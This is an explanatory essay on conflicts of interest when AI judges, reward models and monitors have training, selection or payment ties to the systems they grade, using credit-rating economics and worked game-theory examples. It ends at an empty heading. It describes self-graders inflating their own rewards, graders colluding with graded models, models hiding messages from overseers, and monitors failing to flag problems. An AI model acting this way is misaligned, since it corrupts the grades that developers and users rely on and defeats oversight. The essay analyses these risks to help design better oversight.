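# Conflicts of interest when AI overseers share stakes with the systems they grade

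## How an AI grader can come to have a stake in its grades

AI developers increasingly use AI systems to grade other AI systems. One language model scores another's answers, or reads a log of a software agent's actions and flags any that look dangerous. The grades determine which version of a model gets more training, which one is sold and which actions a safeguard stops. A grader has a conflict of interest when its grades also affect what happens to it. Much of the evidence on the effects of such conflicts comes from financial auditors and bond raters, who have worked under them for decades.

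Every case has three parties. The graded system is the model, product or firm whose conduct or output is scored. The grader assigns the score or rating, or raises the alarm. Someone else relies on the grade without having done the checking. Suppose an engineer must decide whether to release a new customer-service model, and has a second model score a thousand of its replies. The engineer relies on the score directly, and the customers rely on it indirectly. Some of those who rely on grades are face-value users, people or programs that act on a grade without allowing for the grader's incentives. A training script is the clearest example, since it adjusts a model according to the number it receives.

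### Judges, reward models and monitors

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs on request. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a paper on agents that keep improving themselves, includes the instructions for one. The judge receives a criterion and the record of an agent's attempt at a task. It must return one of three verdicts (satisfied, violated, not applicable) with a one-sentence reason, and for a violation it must also give the step number and quote the action word for word. The instructions forbid guessing whether the attempt ultimately succeeded, so that a hunch about the outcome doesn't affect the verdict on the behaviour, but they don't determine what happens to the judge afterwards.

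A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust that model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *CriticGen* (2026) gives LLaVA-Critic, which evaluates answers about images, as an example of a grader that can serve as a reward model, and notes that such methods typically keep evaluation and generation separate. The same model is a judge if its scores go to a human reader instead of a training run.

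A monitor reads another system's actions and flags those that look harmful or forbidden. Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, spent three weeks attacking part of that monitoring to find its weaknesses (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Rating inflation means giving grades that are systematically higher than the grader's own evidence or later outcomes justify. Judges and reward models do this by scoring too generously, while a monitor does it by failing to flag problems, which is harder to notice.

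### Ties through training, selection and pay

A tie is any link through which a grade affects what happens to the grader. In *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems across industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) find clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the firm they audited selected, paid or employed them. AI graders can also have ties through selection and pay, as well as a tie that no human auditor has in the same form, because training can change the grader itself.

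A grader has a training tie when it is trained on a signal that rises with the grades it gives. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simple case. Two small open models each performed a task and then graded their own work between 0 and 1. In one arm of the experiment, that grade was the whole reward.

*AudioRSI* (2026) describes a model that learns to reason about sound recordings, with a copy of its current weights as the critic. The critic compares candidate lines of reasoning in pairs. Each candidate's reward combines its average result against the others with an equally weighted reward based on the outcome. If every comparison has one winner, the group's average result is fixed, so this critic cannot raise all the grades at once. It can still give higher grades to the kind of reasoning the shared weights already favour, and the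 next update may then strengthen that preference in both the model and the critic.

Freezing the judge removes the tie that training creates between it and the model it grades. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a "fixed judge", a frozen copy of the reference model, with a "moving judge" that changes with every update to the graded model. The paper hypothesizes that the fixed judge may give steadier training even where it is the weaker critic.

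A selection tie exists when someone keeps or replaces the grader according to whether its grades please them, even if nobody changes the grader's parameters. A product team that tries four monitors and installs the one that interrupts users least may have a good reason, such as avoiding false alarms, but it has also selected for a monitor that reports less. With outside evaluators, the selection works through access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) brings together earlier studies reporting that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing that access. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer free to choose when it invites reviewers may invite them mainly when it expects favorable results.

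A related problem is rating shopping, in which the graded party gets several grades, or chooses among graders, and uses only the most favourable. A grader that expects its clients to shop has a reason to be lenient even before any client threatens to leave.

A payment tie exists when the firm that runs the grader earns money from the graded party or owns it. Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. AI companies routinely cite its rankings when they launch models. Arena also sells evaluations to those companies, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in December. When LMArena announced the paid service in *AI Evaluations*, it promised to use the same method for every publicly released model "regardless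 of any commercial interest". The public casts the votes, so the company that designs and runs the ranking is the one with the payment tie. Its revenue is enough to establish that tie, but not to determine whether the rankings have been biased.

An assessor that refuses AI companies' money can still depend on them in other ways. METR is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", that is, free use of their models. Its founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, along with its openness at the time to gifts from individual employees of AI companies. METR has since stopped accepting gifts from employees of frontier companies. Smaller assessors are less able to refuse company money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General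 Purpose AI* describes many of them as vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate.

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how auditors are paid. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a stage before the signed law, bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still picks the auditor and decides whether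 to rehire it the next year, so the auditor still depends on the developer for future work. The AEF-1 standard for AI evaluations, cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), takes a milder approach and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure doesn't remove the dependence, but it gives readers a chance to discount the grade.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating is the best-documented payment tie. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) publish letter grades, with AAA at the top, for how likely a bond's issuer, the company or government borrowing the money, is to repay. A better grade lets the issuer borrow more cheaply. From 1909 the agencies mainly sold their ratings to investors, but photocopiers made it easy to share ratings without subscribing. Around 1970 the agencies began charging issuers instead, which is known as issuer-pays. *Dealing with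 the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) credits the change with solving the copying problem and giving agencies access to issuers' private information. It also meant that investors relied on ratings from an agency that the issuer chose, paid and could replace. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings rose to the level of Moody's once S&P also charged issuers. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, wrote the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies into its capital rules for brokers. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021) uses archives to reconstruct the vigorous internal debate about issuer-pays that came before that decision. Under a rule of that kind, an AAA is taken at face value and has the same legal effect whoever paid for it.

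### A stake without a wage

Unlike an agency's analysts, a language model has no salary or firm to protect. It can still have a stake in a grade, in the sense that matters here, if the grade affects which parameters will run next. The model doesn't have to want anything for this to be true.

Suppose a grader with a training tie receives the grade itself as its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest grading earns at most *r*, which is below 1 because the work is imperfect, and a reward one round later counts for a fraction γ of a reward now. Awarding the top mark every time earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). Grading honestly once, and doing as well as possible from then on, earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is less by at least 1 − *r*. Africa and Ting prove this for any case in which the top mark is always available and always brings the full reward. Both conditions hold when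 a model types its own score, but a penalty for false grades would break the second. The proof concerns the best possible policy, and whether a given training run reaches it is an empirical question, but training still pushes the parameters toward higher grades whether or not the model has anything that could be called a motive.

Selection can have a similar effect even when individual judges never change. If a developer keeps discarding strict judges, the one in use after a few rounds will tend to be lenient. Payment works less directly, because the money goes to a firm and can affect the model's grades only through what people at the firm do, such as rewriting the instructions, retraining the model or choosing another version.

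A grader could also have a stake in a stronger sense. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades to influence a later decision, such as whether a developer deploys it, even with no reward attached to the grade. The model would have to represent the consequences of its grades and act on them. The three ties can operate without this ability.

### Interest, bias, shared error and collusion

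You can't tell from an inflated grade alone what caused it, and people often confuse four possible causes. The first is an interest in the result, which a tie to the graded system creates. Among human evaluators, this interest need not be financial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also includes political and ideological conflicts, and describes them as harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

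Self-preference bias, a model's tendency to score its own outputs above others of equal quality, can appear even in a judge that nobody will ever retrain or replace. Shared error occurs when the grader and the graded system have learned the same falsehood from similar data, so the grader gives the wrong answer full marks, whoever wrote it. In collusion, the grader and the graded system coordinate against the person relying on the grade. Charnock and colleagues think outside reviewers should examine whether developers can trust model graders not to collude with the model being trained.

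To isolate the effect of a stake, an experimenter has to change only the link between grade and reward. Africa and Ting compared models whose self-grades were their reward with models that graded themselves under the same instructions but whose reward ignored the grade. On a summarising task, self-grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 with the link and about 0.55 without it. The link cannot explain the 0.55, and some of that gap may not even be overconfidence, because accuracy was measured with ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference summary and scores even good summaries well below 1. The link accounts for the other 0.37, though not necessarily through higher grades alone. One model's accuracy fell to about 0.05 when its grade was the reward, compared with about 0.20 under outside scoring, so the gap also grew because the work got worse.

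An AI grader often has several ties to the system it grades. The person harmed by a wrong grade is often not the one who chose the grader.

| Setup | Training tie | Selection tie | Payment tie | Who loses if the grade is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model grading itself during training | Yes, if the grade feeds the reward | Yes, if its grades help decide which version survives | Yes, one owner | The developer, which trains towards a false score, then the users |
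| A judge from the same developer | Only if the judge's own training rewards high grades | Yes, the developer can swap it | Yes, one owner | Customers who trust the published score |
| A monitor chosen by the product team | Usually none | Yes, strong | Yes, if the firm built both; otherwise through the vendor's fee | Whoever the missed action harms, including outsiders |
| An outside evaluator under contract | None, unless it uses an AI grader trained on its own grades | Yes, through access and renewal | Yes, through the fee | Regulators, investors and the public |

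People disagree about what follows from such ties. Critics of the issuer-pays model, such as Bush, blame inflated ratings on the tie itself. In its strict form, their view is that a grader with a stake will inflate grades until someone removes the stake. Defenders of paid grading, such as the Progressive Policy Institute in its writing on rating agencies, trust reputation to keep graders honest, because a grader caught inflating could lose future business. On a third view, an AI grader makes errors but has no interests, so the task is to measure its errors and correct for them.

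## The view that a grader with a stake will inflate, so the tie must be cut

The most careful argument for this view comes from *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), which models a single rating agency paid by the issuers it rates. The agency is fairly good at telling sound investments from bad ones, and investors who catch it lying ignore it from then on. In the model, the agency lies only under a certain condition, so some agencies with a stake stay honest, contrary to the strict form of the view. But that condition is easy to meet when most investors take ratings at face value.

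### The agency's choice

An issuer has an investment to sell. Half of all such investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and default with probability *p*. An investment returns *R* if it doesn't default and nothing if it does. The game then runs as follows:

1. The agency posts a fee, φ.
2. It receives a private signal, good or bad, which is correct with probability *e* (better than a coin flip, short of certainty). It then proposes a rating, G for good or B for bad.
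3. The issuer sees the proposed rating and decides whether to buy it. If it refuses, it pays nothing and the rating stays secret. Either way it sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors see the price, and the rating if there is one, and decide how many units to buy, up to two.
5. The investment pays out or defaults.

The issuer never buys a B rating, because it could only lower what investors will pay. So the agency earns its fee, φ, only when it gives a G.

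A share α of investors are face-value users, who believe whatever rating they see and infer nothing from a missing one. The remaining investors know how the agency earns its money and allow for it. After a default, everyone learns whether the agency had published a G despite a bad signal. If it had, it loses ρ, the value of its future business. It loses nothing for an honest mistake.

Suppose the signal is bad. An agency that admits this earns no fee and keeps ρ. An agency that reports G earns φ, but the investment really is bad with probability *e* and then defaults with probability *p*, so investors catch the lie with probability *ep*. Lying pays when

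φ + (1 − *ep*)ρ > ρ, which simplifies to φ > *ep*ρ.

After a good signal the agency reports G in any case, since that earns the fee at no risk.

How high can the fee go, if the better-informed investors know that the agency always reports G? Investors require a return of *u* on their first unit and a higher return, *U*, on their second. The issuer can charge the gap between what investors expect to get back and what they require. For a trusting investor buying two G-rated units, that gap is *V*<sub>G</sub> = (1 − (1 − *e*)*p*)*R* − *U* per unit. For anyone buying one unit with no rating, it is *V*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *p*/2)*R* − *u*. With an inflated G the issuer sells two units to each trusting investor and nothing to the others, and so collects 2α*V*<sub>G</sub>. Without a rating it could have sold one unit to everybody for *V*<sub>0</sub>. The difference is the most it will pay for the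 G, so the agency inflates when

2α*V*<sub>G</sub> − *V*<sub>0</sub> > *ep*ρ.

The left side is the gain from inflating and the right side is the expected cost to the agency's reputation.

### A worked example

Let *R* = 100, *p* = 0.4, *e* = 0.9, *u* = 59, *U* = 81 and ρ = 10. After a good signal the chance of default is 0.04, so a trusting investor expects 96 back and *V*<sub>G</sub> is 15. With no rating the chance of default is 0.2, the expected return is 80 and *V*<sub>0</sub> is 21. The gain from inflating is therefore 30α − 21, and the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6. The two are equal at α = 0.82, so the agency is honest unless the share is higher, in which case it gives everything a G.

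The agency's total profits confirm the switch. An honest agency has to keep its fee at or below 3.6, because at any higher fee it would earn more by lying, and informed investors would know that. It collects the fee half the time and always keeps its future business, so it earns 1.8 + 10 = 11.8. At α = 0.82, an inflating agency collects 3.6 every time and loses its future business with probability 0.18, so it earns 3.6 + 8.2, also 11.8. If every investor is trusting, inflating earns 17.2.

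The switch to inflating reduces the total surplus. With no agency, trade in this example creates a surplus of 21. An honest agency raises that to about 28, because investors can safely buy a second unit of the good investments. Just past the switch, the surplus drops to about 16, because informed investors have left the market and trusting ones are buying second units that return 80 on average when they require 81. Bolton and colleagues find the same ordering in general, with an inflating agency worse than none.

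Changing one number at a time moves the switching point a good deal.

| Change to the example | Share of face-value investors above which the agency inflates |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.82 |
| No future business to lose (ρ = 0) | 0.70 |
| Future business worth twice as much (ρ = 20) | 0.94 |
| Future business worth more than 25 | Never inflates |
| More accurate signal (*e* = 0.95) | 0.73 |
| Less accurate signal (*e* = 0.8) | Never inflates |

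I wouldn't have guessed the effect of accuracy.

Trusting investors pay more for an investment rated G by a more accurate agency, so that agency has more to gain from giving a bad investment a G. Accuracy also makes a false rating easier to expose, and Bolton and colleagues call the overall effect ambiguous. In this example the first effect is far larger.

So far ρ has been set outside the model. Bolton and colleagues also try a two-period version, in which future business is worth only what the agency will earn from it. In the last period the agency has no future business to lose, so it inflates. In the first it stays honest only if second-period profits count for more than 1/(*ep*) times as much as present ones, or about 2.8 times in the example. This threshold doesn't depend on the share of trusting investors. An agency that expects to stay in business indefinitely may have more reason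 to be honest than one with only two periods.

The same algebra supports cutting the tie. The agency is tempted to inflate because it earns more for a G than for a B. If the issuer pays the same for both, inflating earns the agency nothing extra, and any chance of losing future business is enough to deter it. Paying more for a B would lead the agency to report B every time, because nobody in the game punishes a false B. Bolton and colleagues therefore favour fees paid before the rating, though they note that this alone would not stop issuers from hiding bad ratings.

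Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, link the tie to low effort rather than inflation. In their main model the agency doesn't lie, but it chooses how hard to work and nobody can observe its effort. Rating errors are larger when the issuer orders the rating than when investors do. A flat fee doesn't fix this, because an agency that earns the same whatever happens has no reason to work hard. Their best contract makes pay depend on the rating and on how the project then performs, so on this account the grader should keep a stake, but one that rewards accuracy.

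### From bonds to AI graders

The inflation condition applies only loosely to AI graders, and the fee is the first difficulty. In the ratings game, the agency that decides the rating also collects the fee. An evaluation company fits this description, although its money may come through another product. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses companies that sell a developer training data and also rank its models, which gives them an incentive to design tests that suit the client. When the grader is a language model, the company gets the money, so the "fee" has to stand for whatever changes the model or keeps it in service. The agency in the game also keeps its fee low so that its ratings will be believed. A developer choosing a training reward doesn't have this concern and could easily set the reward too high.

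Losing future use has a clearer meaning for a company with clients than for a model, which the developer retrains or retires and whose record a new label can clear. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a developer replacing a penalised "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1%. In-house judges pose a worse problem because the developer both rewards and punishes them, whereas in the ratings game the issuer pays and investors punish. If the developer is quicker to drop a judge that embarrasses it than one that flatters it, the prospect of future use adds to the judge's gain from inflating.

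Inside a training run, the share α is 1, because a training script accepts every score it receives. Outside, nobody has a good count of the programs that act on a published score, and the share may also depend on how people set those programs up. In *Under the Influence* (2026), researchers gave language-model agents both benevolent and malicious advice, and either kind could sway them. When asked to rate the advice from −1 to 1 before acting, the agents gave benevolent advice 0.54 on average and malicious advice −0.47. They could tell the difference, but didn't reliably use that ability unprompted. Although advice is different from a grade, a program that reads grades could have the same weakness. Good monitoring could also raise α. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if AI monitors lead people to rely more on AI agents, a failure will do wider damage.

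A bond defaults on a particular day, and Bolton and colleagues assume that investors then find out for certain whether the rating agency lied, a simplification they admit is somewhat extreme. An overrated chatbot mostly disappoints people. If no event prompts anyone to go back and check the grade, a grader who inflates it is unlikely to be caught, so the expected penalty is small.

A rule that makes release depend on a passing grade also makes a false pass worth more. In the worked example, the issuer can always sell without a rating, and that option, worth 21, limits what it will pay for a G. If a passing grade is instead a condition of sale, as it is when a company won't release a model that fails its safety tests, a G is worth at least 21 to the issuer however few investors are trusting, because even informed investors will buy one unit at the unrated price. That exceeds the cost of 3.6,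 so the agency inflates at every value of α. Bolton and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their set-up.

### Buying the overseer

Everyone in the ratings industry knows who pays the agency. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) instead looks at payments hidden from the person relying on the report. Its model has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults, but can understate it.

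A fixed wage for the engineer solves the problem if the principal can see every payment. The engineer gains nothing by lying, and the principal can cut the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, a small favour is enough to get a clean report, because each reported fault costs the worker money and the engineer loses nothing by leaving it out. The engineer's reports then become worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole expects most such favours to be non-monetary.

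To prevent the deal, the principal must make an honest report worth at least as much to the worker and engineer together as a false one. If reporting a fault costs the worker 50, the engineer must earn at least 50 more for reporting it than for staying silent, because the worker would pay up to 50 for silence. This is the condition in Tirole's 1986 version, where the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. The earlier paper suggests another solution, which is to make the supervisor's pay depend on a later result, if some later result reveals quality.

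This complicates the advice to cut the tie. A fixed wage removes the temptation of an open fee, but it also means a small secret bribe can sway the overseer. A bonus for finding faults guards against bribery only if the overseer can't invent them, and an AI monitor can raise false alarms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would bar evaluators from earning extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Other safeguards would then have to catch secret favours.

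An overseer can also take a bribe not to monitor at all, so it never has evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. That is mildly encouraging for AI monitors, which can read logs cheaply.

One company might secretly offer another a consulting contract or a promise of future access. What one model could offer another is less clear, but two models that take turns grading each other could trade leniency. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents can hide messages in ordinary text without an overseer noticing. This suggests that models could make such a deal secretly, but not that any grader has done so.

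### Calls for separation in AI oversight

Idowu and colleagues apply the principle to AI systems. They want overseer agents to have no stake in the reward pursued by the agents they monitor, and they don't want the team that trains agents for performance to set the thresholds for detecting collusion. *Key Institutional Considerations* applies the principle to today's market for AI evaluation, which it compares with issuer-pays ratings. It argues that companies should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator.

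Raji and colleagues call for auditors whose selection and pay are independent of the companies they audit. Some of their evidence concerns employees. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These cases are closer to the step in the ratings game where the issuer sees a bad rating and keeps it private, since nobody inflated a grade.

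Few of these writers want to cut every tie. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should avoid payments "or other rewards" that depend on the outcome, but they think a ban on everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical and undesirable. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies. A strict rule could leave very few qualified people to do the work.

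### Does the grader have to calculate?

The rating agency in the model works out what investors will believe and weighs a fee today against future business. An obvious objection is that there is little reason to think a language model does anything similar when it scores answers.

Some evidence supports the objection. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested language models by having them choose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When the expected payoff was listed beside each option, the models almost always chose the option with the highest payoff, suppressing information under one rule and telling the truth under the other. When they had only a description of the rule and had to work out the best choice themselves, they calculated poorly and chose the truthful report much less often.

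Models can do this sort of arithmetic in some settings. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) prints the reasoning of a model advising on whether to cancel a research programme. The model calculated that forecast income was $30,000 short of the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus, and that cancelling would save $75,000. This is a single trace, and the bonus belonged to someone else, so it is weak evidence of whether a grader would pursue a stake of its own.

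The better reply is that a grader can inflate without calculating. Let *x* be the probability that it gives a G after a bad signal, and suppose that training makes each behaviour more common in proportion to how much higher its payoff is. In the simplest such rule, *x* changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(φ − *ep*ρ). Inflation spreads when φ is greater than *ep*ρ and dies out when it is smaller, which is the same threshold that the calculating agency uses. The grader has to inflate occasionally at first, or training has no inflation to reinforce. Selecting lenient judges can also produce inflation, even if the judges learn nothing.

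Pricing software shows that simple learners can behave this way. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody told them to collude and they couldn't communicate. In a similar simulation by Chica and colleagues, a penalty for pricing above the market average sharply reduced the collusion, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated it. The programs responded to gains and penalties much as a calculating firm would, but they were setting prices, and a language model's training is far messier.

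A grader that doesn't weigh consequences may even be more dangerous. A rating agency can fear a scandal that is years away, but training responds only to penalties that arrive before it ends. If the bad outcome comes to light later, ρ is effectively zero and the grader has learned only from the fee.

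## The view that reputation and competition keep graders honest

Defenders of paid grading accept that the grader has a stake, but argue that its largest stake is in its credibility, so inflating grades hurts its own business. A bond issuer, for example, pays for a rating because investors trust it. If investors stop trusting the agency, its AAA rating no longer lowers borrowing costs, and issuers have no reason to buy one.

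Credit rating agencies have made this argument to the officials who oversee them. Standard & Poor's called its ratings business "wholly dependent on continued market confidence" in *Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies in the U.S. Securities Markets* (2002). It had more than 37,000 issuers as clients and said that no fee or group of fees was worth risking its reputation. After the mortgage crisis, two Moody's executives told a Senate subcommittee that the company's success depended on its reputation for accuracy (McDaniel and Yoshizawa, 2010, *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*). They added that charging investors would only move the conflict, since investors who already hold a bond gain from a higher rating and those about to buy it gain from a lower one.

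Both statements come from companies with an interest in avoiding new rules. Mandel (2020) argues the case from outside the industry in *Credit Rating Agencies*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute. Credit booms always end, Mandel argues, and investigators then go through the agencies' ratings and internal files, so agencies have reason to be careful during the boom. Mandel also argues that reputation rewards effort, whereas if a central body assigned agencies to bonds at random, an agency would get as much work for an average job as for an excellent one.

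Mandel also concedes that unpredictable events make it hard to judge an agency by how its ratings turn out, and would instead judge it by whether it follows its published methods. That is a large concession, because an agency can follow a lenient method exactly.

### How long honesty can last

*Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) presents a formal model in which reputation keeps ratings sound. In *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation does so only under certain conditions. *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* (Lo, 2012) restates the 2009 model with an agency that sets its own fee.

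In each round a new firm seeks money for a project, which is good with probability λ. The rating agency can see whether the project is good. As in the ratings game of Bolton and colleagues, only a good rating earns a fee, and investors never again trust an agency they catch lying. In this model, investors catch every lie before the next round, because bad projects always fail. No investor takes ratings at face value, and the fee depends on how much investors trust the agency. These assumptions all favour the view that reputation keeps graders honest.

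Let *w* be the fee when investors trust the agency completely, and let δ be the value today of one unit of income a round later. An agency that is always honest earns *w* on good projects and nothing on bad ones, so its future business is worth δλ*w*/(1 − δ) today. When a bad project arrives, the agency can take *w* now and lose that future. Honesty pays if

δλ*w*/(1 − δ) ≥ *w*, which simplifies to δ(1 + λ) ≥ 1.

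The size of the fee doesn't matter, because a higher fee raises the reward for lying and the value of future business in the same proportion. If half of all projects are good, income next round must be worth at least two-thirds as much as income now for the agency to stay honest. If only one in ten is good, it must be worth at least 91% as much, because an honest agency rarely gets paid and so has less future income to lose. Reputation is therefore least effective in markets full of bad projects, where investors most need an honest rating.

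### Building trust and spending it

When the condition fails, how often the agency lies depends on its reputation, which is the probability investors assign to its being a committed agency that would never lie. An opportunistic agency, which lies when lying pays, can raise its reputation by giving a bad rating and forgoing the fee. As its reputation rises, it can charge more for a good rating and has less trust left to gain from honesty. Above a certain level of reputation, it gives a good rating to every bad project.

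Suppose that δ is 0.6, half of all projects are good, and the fee rises in a straight line from zero, when a good rating tells investors nothing, to *w*, when they are sure it is true. Solving Lo's equations for this case gives these figures:

| Reputation | Chance that an opportunistic agency passes a bad project | Chance that an agency with this reputation does so, whichever kind it is |
|---|---|---|
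| 0.50 | 53% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 71% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 89% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 5% |

Investors are right to take comfort from a rating agency's good reputation, since most agencies that have one are committed to honest ratings. But opportunistic agencies are most dangerous when their reputation is good.

Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if the agency earns enough from work other than rating complex products like the mortgage bonds behind the 2008 crisis. They reason that an agency caught rating complex products dishonestly loses its other business too, so it has more to lose by being dishonest. In the example above, the agency becomes honest if other work brings in a quarter of its income.

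Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, doubts that rating agencies have much to lose from a damaged reputation. Investors can check the rating of an ordinary company bond against the company's public accounts, so they may keep using those ratings after the agency has lost credibility elsewhere.

The value of a reputation also changes with the economy. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro model a rating agency whose fee income and default risks vary over time, and find that it is more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom. This weakens Mandel's argument, which relies on agencies being careful during booms because they expect an investigation afterwards.

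### What competition adds

Lo finds that competition can make rating agencies less honest, even though users who distrust one agency can turn to another. Rival agencies compete for firms with good projects by offering them discounts, which makes an honest agency's future less profitable. The reward for passing a bad project stays the same, so the agency risks less by lying. In Lo's model, where a lone agency would already lie some of the time, adding an equally or less trusted rival makes lying more common or leaves it unchanged.

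Lo contrasts this with Hörner's work on ordinary product markets, where competition improves quality because dissatisfied customers can leave. The markets probably differ because a restaurant's customers eat the food themselves, whereas the firm that chooses a rating agency isn't the one that loses money on a false rating.

New entrants may not help much either. In *Reputation as an Entry Barrier in the Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2012), a newcomer has to build a reputation quickly to survive, which makes its promise to rate truthfully hard to believe.

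### The conditions for reputational discipline

Reputation can keep a grader honest only if failures come to light soon and people can trace them to the grader. The people who rely on the grade must also bear the loss when it is wrong and be able to switch to another grader.

A delay in discovering the lie matters because an agency that has lied once has nothing to lose by lying again until someone finds out. Lo's model has no such delay, but it is easy to add. With δ at 0.9 and half the projects good, honesty is still more profitable if the agency can keep working for four more rounds before investors discover the lie, but not if it can keep working for five.

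Tracing a failure to the grader is harder than noticing it, because a sound bond can also default through bad luck. Elamin argues that honesty depends on whether anyone can verify the rating, and shows that without verification even the most patient agency won't reveal everything it knows. If outsiders verify only some ratings, the share they must check depends on the agency's patience, δ. Adding random checks to Lo's model, again with half the projects good, gives a minimum share of (1 − δ)/(δλ). That is 22% when δ is 0.9 and 86% when δ is 0.7. When δ is below two-thirds, even checking every rating isn't enough.

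Outsiders also need to see the ratings. KBRA (2026), a US rating agency, says it uses the same methods and committees for unpublished ratings as for published ones and includes both in an annual study of rating stability. Outsiders can read the study's totals, but they can't check individual unpublished ratings.

Reputation can reward the wrong behavior even when every error is traced to the grader who made it. Mariano, writing on VoxEU, argues that caring about reputation isn't the same as caring about reliable ratings. Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain the mechanism in Mariano's model in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the theory. An agency that is unsure of its private information and wants to look accurate gives the rating that most people already expect to prove right, and so withholds the only information it had that investors lacked.

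The same survey describes Partnoy's rival theory that rules like the 1975 one on brokers' capital let agencies sell "regulatory licenses", ratings that institutions need whether or not they believe them. A fund's clients bear much of the loss from a false rating, but they don't choose the agency. Under such a rule, an agency could lose its reputation but keep its customers, as long as it kept its official recognition.

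### A faster record for AI graders

An AI judge's record can build up much faster than a rating agency's. Standard & Poor's reported in 2002 that 0.52% of the issuers it initially rated AAA had defaulted over 15 years. An investor would need to follow roughly two thousand AAA issuers for 15 years to reliably distinguish that record from one twice as bad. A company that uses an AI judge can include 200 answers it knows are bad among those the judge grades in an afternoon. A judge that passes 5% of bad answers has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of catching all 200.

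The company can also rerun the judge on the same answers with the writer's name removed, or give identical answers to several rival judges. Both checks are cheap, and switching to a better judge may take only a small change to the company's software. A developer that uses a judge to improve its own product suffers some of the harm from false grades, so it has much more reason to look for them than a developer that wants a flattering score to publish.

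Hidden cases work only if the judge can't recognise them and someone knows the right answer. An engineer can plant a bug in a program and see whether the judge finds it. Nobody knows whether a piece of medical advice will turn out well in ten years, or how a model would behave in an untested situation. A judge could earn an excellent record on planted bugs while inflating the grades that nobody can check, much as Elamin suggests an agency could keep its bond business after failing on complex products. Comparing rival judges doesn't fully solve this, because it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If developers keep the judges that agree with the rest, they will select for the conformity that Mariano describes.

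When developers replace judges often, delays in discovering bad grades do more to weaken reputation as a check. A judge used for three months may score millions of answers, so daily checks could affect its grading for most of that time. But if the consequences of a bad grade take a year to appear, the developer will have replaced the judge by then, and only the supplier's reputation can still suffer.

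Reputation also depends on whoever publishes the record. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a trading platform that reports sellers' reputations to buyers and earns a commission on each sale. In the model, the platform has an incentive to inflate the reputations because more trust brings more sales. A marketplace that ranked AI judges and took a commission would have the same incentive.

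### Competing regulators under government oversight

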